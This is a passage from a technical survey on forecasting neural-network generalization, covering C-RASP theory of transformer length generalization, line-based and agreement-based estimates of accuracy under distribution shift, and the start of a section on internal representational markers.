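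Programs can also count the results of earlier comparisons. To check that brackets are balanced and nest at most four deep, a program first computes the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to each position. It then counts the positions where this difference is below 0 or above 4, and accepts the input if there are none and the final difference is 0.

Every C-RASP program that uses positions only in the two permitted ways has an equivalent limit transformer. Finding such a program for a task therefore proves that the idealized learner will length-generalize on that task. If the program doesn't use positions at all, the result also holds for transformers without position encodings.

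### What counting cannot do

C-RASP is fully defined, so we can prove that no C-RASP program solves certain tasks. Parity is one such task. Another, which looks trivial, is deciding whether the last symbol other than e is a b in a string of a's, b's and e's. Counting the b's doesn't show which letter came last, and looking back a fixed distance doesn't help either, because any number of e's can follow that letter.

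Huang and colleagues prove that no limit transformer can copy arbitrary strings, because too little information can pass from the first half of the input to the second. In an input of 2N tokens, everything a limit transformer computes in the second half depends on the first half only through a message whose length grows in proportion to log N, which is roughly the space needed for a fixed number of counts. Copying a random string of 1,000 binary digits requires all 1,000 bits. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the message would have to contain about 100 counts. For a million digits it would have to contain about 50,000, so no fixed number of counts is enough for every length. A similar argument covers addition.

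A transformer can copy a sequence when every token in it occurs only once. Attention heads called induction heads look up the current token in the original, and the network outputs the token that followed it there. If a token occurs twice and is followed by a different token each time, the lookup is ambiguous.

### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic problems and 17 simple formal languages from an earlier benchmark. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had 101 to 150. An answer counted as correct only if the output was right at every step. Thirteen of the languages have C-RASP programs that use positions in the permitted ways, and Huang and colleagues proved that the other four have none. Transformers with position encodings generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 languages with such programs but not on the other four. Results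 on the algorithmic problems also matched the theory.

Older theories predicted these failures less well. Circuit complexity gives an upper limit on what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. That limit is TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can count. All of these tasks are in TC⁰, so the theory gives no reason to expect transformers to fail on any of them. A standard division of languages into "star-free" and non-star-free gets individual cases backwards. It classes the last-symbol task as simpler and "an even number of a's and nothing else" as harder, but transformers with position encodings fail on the first and succeed on the second.

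Some of this was accommodation, because experimenters had already published results on many of the tasks. Huang and colleagues also chose their training settings by searching for ones that worked on inputs of up to 100 tokens, twice the training length. That made success somewhat easier, which makes the failures more convincing.

### Two nearly identical languages

A harder test uses tasks whose outcomes are hard to guess. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a good pair, both of them regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The first, (ab+bbaa)\*, contains every string made by joining blocks of `ab` and `bbaa` in any order. The second, (ab+aabb)\*, differs only in the order of the letters in the longer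 block, which is `aabb` instead of `bbaa`.

The language (ab+bbaa)\* has a C-RASP program, but (ab+aabb)\* doesn't. As expected, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols kept near-perfect accuracy on longer strings for the first language, while their accuracy fell sharply for the second.

Over a long string, a count that rises with every block eventually exceeds any fixed number in the program. After that, comparing the two always gives the same answer. Only counts that return to the same value after every block remain useful. Yang, Veseli and colleagues call these counts balanced.

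In the second language, both blocks contain equal numbers of a's and b's, so the number of a's minus the number of b's is 0 after each complete block. This difference is 1 after both `a` and `aab`, but either letter can follow `a`, while only b can follow `aab`. A program that can't distinguish these two prefixes can't reject `aababb`, which is not in the language.

Adding more counters doesn't help. The block `aabb` is the block `ab` with another `ab` inserted in the middle. For `ab` to leave a counter unchanged, its a and b must cancel. The outer a and b of `aabb` then cancel too, because the final b of each block has the same effect on the counter unless another counter already differs between the two cases. For `aabb` to leave the counter unchanged as well, the inserted `ab` must cancel by itself, so the counter has the same value after `aab` as after `a`.

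In the first language, the number of `a`s minus the number of `b`s rises to 1 during `ab` and falls to −2 during `bbaa`, so the two blocks never move the count between the same two values. The count is −1 after both `b` and `bba`, which are again different situations, but here a second counter can distinguish them. It adds 1 whenever a `b` brings the first count to −1 and subtracts 1 whenever an `a` does.

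| Read so far in the block | a's minus b's | Second counter | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | a or b |
| `a` | 1 | 0 | b |
| `b` | −1 | 1 | b |
| `bb` | −2 | 1 | a |
| `bba` | −1 | 0 | a |

Both counters return to 0 at the end of either block, and each row has a different pair of values. The same method fails for (ab+aabb)\*. A counter could separate `a` from `aab` if it added 1 whenever an `a` brought the first count to 1 and subtracted 1 whenever a `b` did. But it would also rise by 1 with every `ab` block and never come back down. A network that relied on such a counter might do well on inputs of 50 symbols and fail on inputs of 150.

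The contrast depends on how Yang, Veseli and colleagues set up the experiment. They left out position encodings and inserted a separator after every symbol, and the network had to answer at the separator. Otherwise it could have easily told `a` from `aab` in a valid string by looking at the last symbol, which is an a in the first and a b in the second. They argue that a network that really tracks the state should cope with irrelevant material between the symbols. That seems reasonable, but a transformer with position encodings might well handle both languages without the separators.

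### An algorithm that makes the forecast

Yang, Veseli and colleagues also automated the reasoning. Their procedure takes a machine that recognises the language and looks at each group of states that the machine can leave and return to. For each group, it does the following:

1. Find every balanced counter that gives each symbol a fixed weight. This means solving a set of linear equations, one for each step from one state to another.
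2. Sort the states by the values of these counters. States with the same values stay together.
3. Find the balanced counters that can also use this sorting, as the second counter above uses the first, and sort the states again.
4. Stop when a round separates no further states.

The language has a C-RASP program if and only if every state ends up on its own in every group. The procedure runs in polynomial time and can decide some cases immediately. For (ab+bba)\*, the weights of a and b must cancel in the block `ab`, and the weight of a must cancel twice the weight of b in `bba`. Only weights of zero satisfy both conditions, so there is no balanced counter to start from.

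They applied it to 125 regular languages, most of them generated automatically. For each language, they trained small transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. When the language had a C-RASP program, the transformers kept near-perfect accuracy far beyond the training length. For the other languages, accuracy usually collapsed soon after it. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and also when they trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 more complicated languages.

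These are among the cleanest advance predictions in the field. An algorithm classified each language from the machine alone, so nobody could adjust a prediction to fit the result. The predictions are only yes or no, and the researchers defined success as accuracy close to the in-distribution level at more than twice the training length.

They also tried many network sizes for each language and, among the networks with perfect in-distribution accuracy, kept the one that did best on the longest strings. Because this selection favors success, a success shows that some reasonable configuration length-generalizes, not that a typical one does. A failure means that none of the configurations they tried did, which is useful evidence because the theorem doesn't establish when transformers fail.

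An earlier study by Li and Cotterell suggested that transformers consistently fail on any language outside a class called R-trivial, which is a much narrower limit. Both languages in the pair above are outside this class. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that the study used a different training task and tested only three languages that have C-RASP programs but are not R-trivial.

### How long is long enough?

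The theorem guarantees success beyond some length N₀ without giving its value, but researchers can calculate a value for simple programs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proved limits for C-RASP programs with one layer of counting and for some with two. For example, to learn the majority task with one-layer programs, it is enough to see strings whose length is proportional to the square of the largest constant the programs may contain.

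Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute the necessary training length for C-RASP programs in general, even those with only two layers of counting. They show how to turn any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. Suppose one could compute, from a program size, a length by which any two programs of that size that behave differently must disagree on some string. One could then tell whether the equation has a solution by comparing its program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length. No algorithm can do that for every equation, a result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The necessary training length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size.

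Real computers round their numbers, which makes the problem easier. A network that rounds everything to a fixed precision, including the sums inside attention, can no longer count exactly on long inputs. But a training length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and in the worst case it is necessary.

For transformers of this rounded kind, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a bound on the error itself. If a network fits N random training strings of up to K symbols, then with high probability its error at any greater length is at most

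B / (N · p(K)),

where B depends mainly on the sizes of the network and of the smallest network that can do the task. The term p(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a chance of one in s, where s is the number of different symbols and C is a threshold length. If K is below C, p(K) is 0 and there is no guarantee.

With two symbols and a threshold of 15, p(15) is 1 in 32,768, because all 15 trials must succeed, while p(30) is about 0.57. Doubling the string length from 15 to 30 therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of almost 19,000. Making strings even longer helps little, since p(K) can't exceed 1. Henry and colleagues report experiments that support the prediction that a few long strings can help more than many short ones.

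Unlike the other theories in this area, the formula gives a number, in this case for length. But it is vacuous as a forecast for a language model, because the proof's threshold C grows so steeply with the size of the network and its vocabulary that it would exceed the length of any text ever written.

### Pretrained language models

All of these experiments used small networks that had trained on nothing but the task. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, asked whether the same limits apply to language models, which have read billions of words first. They used retrieval and copying tasks on strings of letters and digits. In a retrieval task, the model must find a given character in a string and report the one next to it. They proved which versions have C-RASP programs:

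| Task | Program exists? |
|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of a character that occurs once | Yes |
| Find the neighbour of its first occurrence, if it occurs several times | Yes |
| Find the neighbour of its last occurrence | No |
| Copy a string without repeated characters | Yes |
| Copy a string with repeated characters | No |

The answers are the same whether the model must report the character on the right or the left, and whether it must copy forwards or backwards.

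They gave these tasks to four open models released in 2024, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The models saw a few worked examples and then strings of 10 to 50 characters. The results departed from the theory in three ways. Every model was better at finding the neighbour to the right than the one to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. The models often failed to find the neighbour of a first occurrence, although a program exists for that task. They also copied strings with repeated characters forwards almost perfectly, a task for which there is no program.

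The last result doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory concerns inputs longer than those in training and 50 characters is short for a language model. So the researchers asked the models to copy meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. The models made errors, and nearly all began just after a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph, which makes the lookup by induction heads ambiguous. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers without a mistake, presumably because the meaning helped them predict the right continuation.

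To find out whether the other two departures came from the architecture or from pretraining, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task separately. They trained it on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. This time, as the theory predicts, accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a program and fell on every task without one. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

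They traced the difference between forward and backward copying to the attention heads. Training on ordinary text constantly requires a model to predict what follows a word that appeared earlier, which strengthens induction heads, but seldom requires it to recall what came before that word. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, while disabling the heads that look up the preceding token had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened these preceding-token heads.

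C-RASP thus seems to predict what a transformer can learn to do reliably on longer inputs, but not what a pretrained model will do when prompted, which also depends on what its training text happened to reinforce. The asymmetry can matter in practice. Given a list of software changes, the Llama models could repeat the relevant ones in order almost perfectly, but did worse at listing them in reverse.

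The fine-tuning result comes from a single model. Huang and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover rotary position encoding, a newer kind that most current language models use. So far, only experiments support applying the theorem's predictions to these models.

### Writing out the steps

Language models solve many problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In principle this removes the limits of a fixed number of layers, because a transformer with suitable weights and enough steps can simulate any computer program. But a transformer trained on short examples also has to learn the steps and continue them correctly on longer inputs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position encodings, this is guaranteed only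 for problems in TC⁰, the class that also limits transformers that answer without intermediate steps.

Even on those problems, success depends on the format of the steps. No C-RASP program computes parity directly, but one can generate a chain of thought that does. The model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and so on until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. For an input with three 1s, it writes four words and ends on "odd". At each step, the model only has to compare two counts and look at the previous word.

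Harder problems still pose two obstacles, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. The second is another form of the last-symbol task. To make copying possible, Kraus and colleagues attach a unique marker, or signpost, to each item so that no lookup is ambiguous. To track changing values, they have the model record the old value along with the new one at each change. If a variable's record is "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its value is now 1. The model can therefore find the current value by counting the entries, whatever their order. They prove that with both techniques, and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, the idealized learner can length-generalize on any computation.

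Kraus and colleagues then trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30. On parity, a format that records changes worked up to length 60, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On a task of tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved it further.

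Similar formats helped three larger models without additional training. In one test, the models had to give the final values of variables after many lines of code, and comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" made them more accurate. The theory predicts this, but the comments also repeat each new value, which might help for simpler reasons.

These guarantees again concern the idealized learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* analyses gradient descent itself, on artificial state-tracking tasks, and proves that the task's algebraic structure determines how far the learned reasoning extends. Neither C-RASP nor the change-recording format can yet be applied to everyday reasoning, because C-RASP requires an exact definition of the task and the format requires knowing the steps of the computation. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are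 often unclear for real-world problems.

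## Estimating accuracy on new data from accuracy, agreement and confidence

C-RASP requires an exact definition of the task, which exists for a bracket language but not for recognising a cat. Another approach starts from measurements of earlier models. If their accuracy fell on new data in a regular pattern, a forecaster can extend that pattern to the next model without knowing why it holds.

### Accuracy on the line

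Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from its training distribution (ID) and from a different distribution (OOD). They then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts, models as different as nearest neighbours, logistic regression and vision transformers fell close to one straight line. Training for longer, using more data or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not away from it. This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line.

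Rescaling both axes with the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, makes the points fit a straight line much better. Equal distances on an ordinary axis don't represent equal progress, because going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The transform replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

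The table gives the R² of the fitted line for several shifts. CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2 are new test sets collected by closely following the procedures used for the originals.

| Training data | Test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
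| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images where the task is to detect tumours and the test images come from a new hospital. Networks with about 95% accuracy on ID images scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

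### A worked prediction

In a later paper, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, published the fitted line for neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2:

probit(new accuracy) = 0.768 · probit(old accuracy) − 0.287.

Suppose a new network scores 95% on CIFAR-10. The probit of 95% is 1.645, so the right-hand side is 0.976. Converting this back gives a forecast of 83.6% on CIFAR-10.2. The same calculation gives 76% for a network that scores 90%, and 64% for one that scores 80%.

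The line predicts a single accuracy, well below the old one, whereas the Ben-David bound would allow any accuracy within a wide band around the old one. The formula also gives a sensible result for a network that guesses at random. With ten equally common classes, such a network scores 10% on any test set, and the formula converts 10% into 10.2%.

But someone must already have labelled CIFAR-10.2 and tested other networks on it, so the line can predict a new model's accuracy on that dataset but can't predict accuracy on a new distribution.

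### Why the points might form a line

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for a simple case with two equally common classes. The inputs of one class form a round cloud centred on μ, and those of the other form an identical cloud centred on −μ. Both have spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes the score θ · x for an input x and answers with its sign. The scores within each class follow a bell curve, so

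probit(accuracy) = (θ · μ) / (σ · |θ|),

where |θ| is the length of θ. This is why the probit is the natural scale here.

The shift moves the centre to α · μ + β · Δ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting these values gives

probit(new accuracy) = (α / γ) · probit(old accuracy) + (β / (γσ)) · cos,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, the cosine is smaller than 0.009 in size at least 95% of the time. The last term therefore nearly vanishes, and every linear classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ.

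The argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. A shift that reverses a shortcut feature violates this assumption, because models trained on the same data may all rely on that feature.

It also assumes that the clouds keep their shape. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding random noise with the same spread in every direction changes the shape. The theory implies that noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs should restore the line. Miller and colleagues tried this, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They came up with the explanation after seeing the exception, but this experiment was new and could have contradicted it.

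Pretraining on other data may also cause exceptions, since those data may contain information about the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but followed a different one for the wildlife camera images. Networks trained only on ImageNet formed a line closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2, which suggests that its images are also harder.

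### Replacing labels with agreement

A forecaster usually has no labels from the new distribution. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between neural networks can often stand in for them:

1. Take several networks trained for the same task. Measure how often each pair gives the same answer on held-out ID data and on unlabelled new data.
2. Apply the probit transform to these rates and fit a line.
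3. If the pairs lie close to the line, assume that accuracy follows the same line, and use it to convert a network's ID accuracy into a forecast.

For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. It predicts 87.6% accuracy for the network that scores 95% on CIFAR-10, 4 points higher than the forecast from labelled data. CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six strongly linear shifts where the slopes of the two lines differed by more than chance would explain. On CIFAR-10.1, an earlier reproduction of CIFAR-10, the two forecasts for this network are 88.6% and 87.9%.

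A refined version also uses how often the network agrees with each of the others on the new data. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.1 points for CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 for the satellite images and 2.1 for ImageNet-V2. They were off by about 5 points on average for Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Someone with only one network can use copies saved at different stages of its training in place of the other networks. This gave errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

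It is surprising that this works, because two networks can agree on a wrong answer. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. For random forests, kernel methods and several other model types, accuracy followed the usual line but agreement followed a different one.

Baek and colleagues point out that the method comes with a check, because in their tests accuracy fell on a line when agreement did. The check can't guarantee that accuracy falls on a line, though, because swapping all the labels in the new data would change accuracy but not agreement.

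### Counting confident answers

Most classifiers attach a probability, called the confidence, to each answer. Average confidence is an obvious estimate of accuracy, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses confidence only to separate answers that are probably right from answers that are probably wrong:

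1. On labelled ID data, choose a threshold so that the share of answers with lower confidence equals the error rate.
2. On the new data, find the share of answers below the same threshold. That share is the forecast error rate.

Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of held-out images, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all held-out images. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of new images, the predicted error rate on the new images is 25%.

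ATC needs only one network. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, its estimates were more accurate than the agreement method's on ImageNet-V2, where they were off by 1.1 points, but much less accurate on Camelyon17, where they were off by 11.9 points. ATC works poorly when the network is confidently wrong. Neither ATC nor the agreement method is designed to give an upper limit on the true error, unlike the bounds based on disagreement discrepancy.

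### Ten methods on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Earlier papers had often compared only models with the same architecture, which mostly gave correlations above 0.95. *ODP-Bench* compared models with different architectures, as an engineer choosing between available models would.

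Averaging their results by type of shift gives the following:

| Type of shift | Datasets | All ten methods | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption, such as noise or blur | 4 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Style, such as sketches instead of photographs | 5 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Way of collecting the data | 8 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Background | 2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
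| Time, region, laboratory batch or adversarial selection | 4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Demographics | 3 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

One of the ten methods gave negative correlations on most datasets, which lowers every figure in the third column except the one for demographics. In the other two columns, the methods still clearly do best on synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers also mostly used to test them.

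The averages hide large differences within a type. Nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7 on NICO++, where photographs show objects in unfamiliar surroundings, but only one did on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, Yu and colleagues tested the models only on the group they classify least accurately. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, that group is blond men. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. The correlation there was 0.39 for ATC and 0.16 for agreement.

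Small group size alone isn't the problem. Yu and colleagues tested five methods separately on each category of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups didn't involve a strong shortcut, and the average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79.

### Tests on foundation models

Many classifiers now build on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 such models on images of white blood cells. They left the models unchanged, fitted a simple classifier to each model's output using images from one source, and tested the classifiers on three collections made with other equipment. Their score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights the five cell types equally.

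On held-out images from the original source, all 15 models scored between 0.98 and 0.997. This narrow range gives little basis for fitting a line that relates these scores to scores on shifted data. The model that ranked first on the held-out images ranked tenth on the collection with the largest shift, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27.

Sharma and Tapadiva also ranked the models by the entropy of their combined predictions on unlabelled images. Entropy is highest when a model gives all five answers equally often and lowest when it always gives the same one. In a test set with equal numbers of each cell type, low entropy suggests that a model is confusing one type with another. On the most shifted collection, this ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking.

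Then they changed the proportions of cell types to resemble real blood, where neutrophils are much more common than the other types. The table shows how far the chosen model scored below the best available model.

| Cell types in the test images | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by accuracy on the original source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to normal blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
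| Extra neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

When cell types appear in realistic proportions, a good model should answer "neutrophil" most of the time. This lowers the entropy of its answers, so the method favours worse models. Two methods based on agreement also did well with equal numbers of each cell type, with correlations of 0.88, but Sharma and Tapadiva didn't test them with realistic proportions.

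*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blends a classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions, and uses the blend in place of the missing labels to estimate the classifier's accuracy. Over 18 sets of shifts, the estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best older method and about 8.5 for ATC. With random predictions in place of CLIP's, the error was 8.1 points, so most of the improvement over ATC came from CLIP.

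The same paper shows how much these figures depend on the models tested. In its tests, ATC was off by about 12 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, while Baek and colleagues had measured errors of 1.2 and 4.4 points on two such variants. Li and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, and Baek and colleagues had noticed that ATC does badly on weak networks.

For language models, *Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line that predicts accuracy from a consistency score, which requires only the model's own answers. A line fitted to eleven models predicted the accuracy of a twelfth to within about 3 points on average. All twelve answered the same questions, so this too was a prediction for a new model, not a new distribution.

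### What an average can hide

A straight-line relationship between accuracy on ID data and accuracy on a whole new dataset can hide a group of inputs on which the models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Suppose one model scores 80% on ID data and another 90%. On 840 of 1,000 new images, the first is right 60% of the time and the second 80%. On the other 160, the first is right 50% of the time and the second 30%. The second model is still more accurate overall, at 72% compared with 58%.

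Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that such groups are common and often large. One of their datasets was Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They used three locations for training and a fourth for testing. Across their models, accuracy at the training locations had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy at the test location, but −0.77 with accuracy on a selected group of about 1,000 photographs, 16% of those from the test location. The selected photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training data, with the animal in the centre and in daylight.

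The result for chest X-rays is more worrying. Models trained on X-rays from four collections classified images from a fifth by whether they showed any medical finding. The correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On that subset, which makes up most of the new images, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy would tend to give a worse one.

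To find a subset, the researchers record which new images each model classifies correctly, then look for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with ID accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so their method, OODSelect, gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen size.

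### Could the selection create the effect?

One objection is that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find a negative correlation. If the models' answers were partly random, the weaker models would do better on some images by chance, and OODSelect would pick those images.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by selecting images with one group of models and calculating the correlation on others. Accidental patterns in the first group's answers should not recur in the second. In a stricter test, the two groups shared no architecture types, which weakened the negative correlations but didn't change the conclusion. Rank correlations gave similar results, so a few extreme models weren't responsible for the findings.

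They also compared other ways of choosing images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the images the search selected aren't simply the hardest. Choosing the images furthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP, often gave positive correlations, so the selected images aren't simply the least familiar either. The search doesn't always succeed. In PACS, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 250 images, or 6% of the total.

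These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't prove that shortcuts are the cause. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, because a better model gives the true answer more often, and a true answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. But three quarters of the X-rays are unlikely to be mislabeled, unless the fifth collection labels borderline cases differently from the other four.

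The subsets are also difficult to describe. "Pleural Other", a category of lung-lining conditions, was modestly more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%). Descriptions written by AI models were unreliable. Finding a subset requires labels for every new image and hundreds or thousands of trained models, so OODSelect can predict how another model will perform on those images but not which images at the next hospital will cause problems.

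When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks, the correlations on the selected images stayed positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against interpreting this as robustness. The models had trained on neither the ID set nor the new one, or possibly on both, so there may have been no shift between the two sets.

### Noisy labels and nuisance features

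In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which the relationship can reverse for a whole dataset. A model can fit wrong training labels only by memorising details unrelated to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. These details may do little harm on ID data, but when a shift changes many of them at once, their combined effect can outweigh that of the useful features.

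They prove this for a linear classifier. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the useful features alone. Let n be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. If their weights are between τ and M in size, then an input with a positive score gets a zero or negative score after the shift with probability at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n · (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

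C is the largest positive score before the shift, σ bounds how much the shift varies, and γ measures how strongly the shift opposes the weights on average. The result requires C to be at most n · τ · γ.

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has magnitude 1, so that τ = M = 1, and let γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 10. With 20 nuisance features, the formula gives no guarantee. With 50, at least 89% of the correctly classified positive inputs become errors, and with 100, more than 99.9% do.

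In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, the shift has a random direction, so its effects on a classifier's score nearly cancel. The theorem instead assumes that the shift opposes the weights, so the effects add up. This explains how a classifier with excellent ID accuracy can fail, but a forecaster would need to know the direction of the shift to use the theorem.

In simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. At the same noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them.

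Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. They altered the data so that the region predicted the label in training but not in testing, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive without the noise, and weaker but still positive for networks that were trained on the noisy labels but didn't fit them all, for instance because training stopped early. A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

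### Does a regularity without a theory count as prediction?

A forecast from a fitted line is an advance prediction if someone commits to it before testing the new model. Similarly, astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles long before anyone could calculate the orbits behind them. The line also gives a specific number, which most theories of neural networks cannot do.

Its predictions are limited, however. The slope and intercept for CIFAR-10.2 describe how much accuracy networks lose on that dataset, and researchers estimated them by testing networks on it. The Gaussian model gives the slope as α/γ, but nobody knows how to calculate α and γ for real photographs without testing models on those photographs.

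Agreement and confidence can be used more widely than accuracy because they don't require labelled data. Estimates based on them depend on the new shift resembling those for which the regularity held, and there is no settled theory of when the regularity will hold. Known exceptions include shortcuts and changes in class frequencies, which are among the failures a forecaster would most want to foresee. Networks that rely on the same shortcut can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

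A simple alternative to these methods is to label about 40 images chosen at random from the new distribution. This gives an estimate of accuracy with an average error of at most 6.3 points, whatever the shift, which is slightly better than the 6.5 points Li and colleagues reported for their method. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore most useful where even 40 labels are hard to get, or where an engineer has to check many models on many new datasets.

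## Warning signs measured inside a trained model

Estimates based on agreement or confidence require unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. An engineer who has none can still examine the trained model and its ID data. A marker is a number computed from these alone to predict OOD performance. The simplest marker is ID accuracy, which works well on the many shifts where accuracy-on-the-line holds. But models with nearly equal ID accuracy can perform very differently OOD, so researchers have looked for better markers inside the network.

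*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying an approach from medicine to neural networks. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats, so they could use a blood test to detect the risk without being able to explain it. Similarly, the researchers measure many quantities in medium-sized networks, find which ones accompany poor OOD performance, and use those to choose between models that people download.

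### Each class as a cloud of points

The last layer before a network's output turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. The output layer divides this space with flat boundaries, so it can tell two classes apart if such a boundary fits between their clouds.

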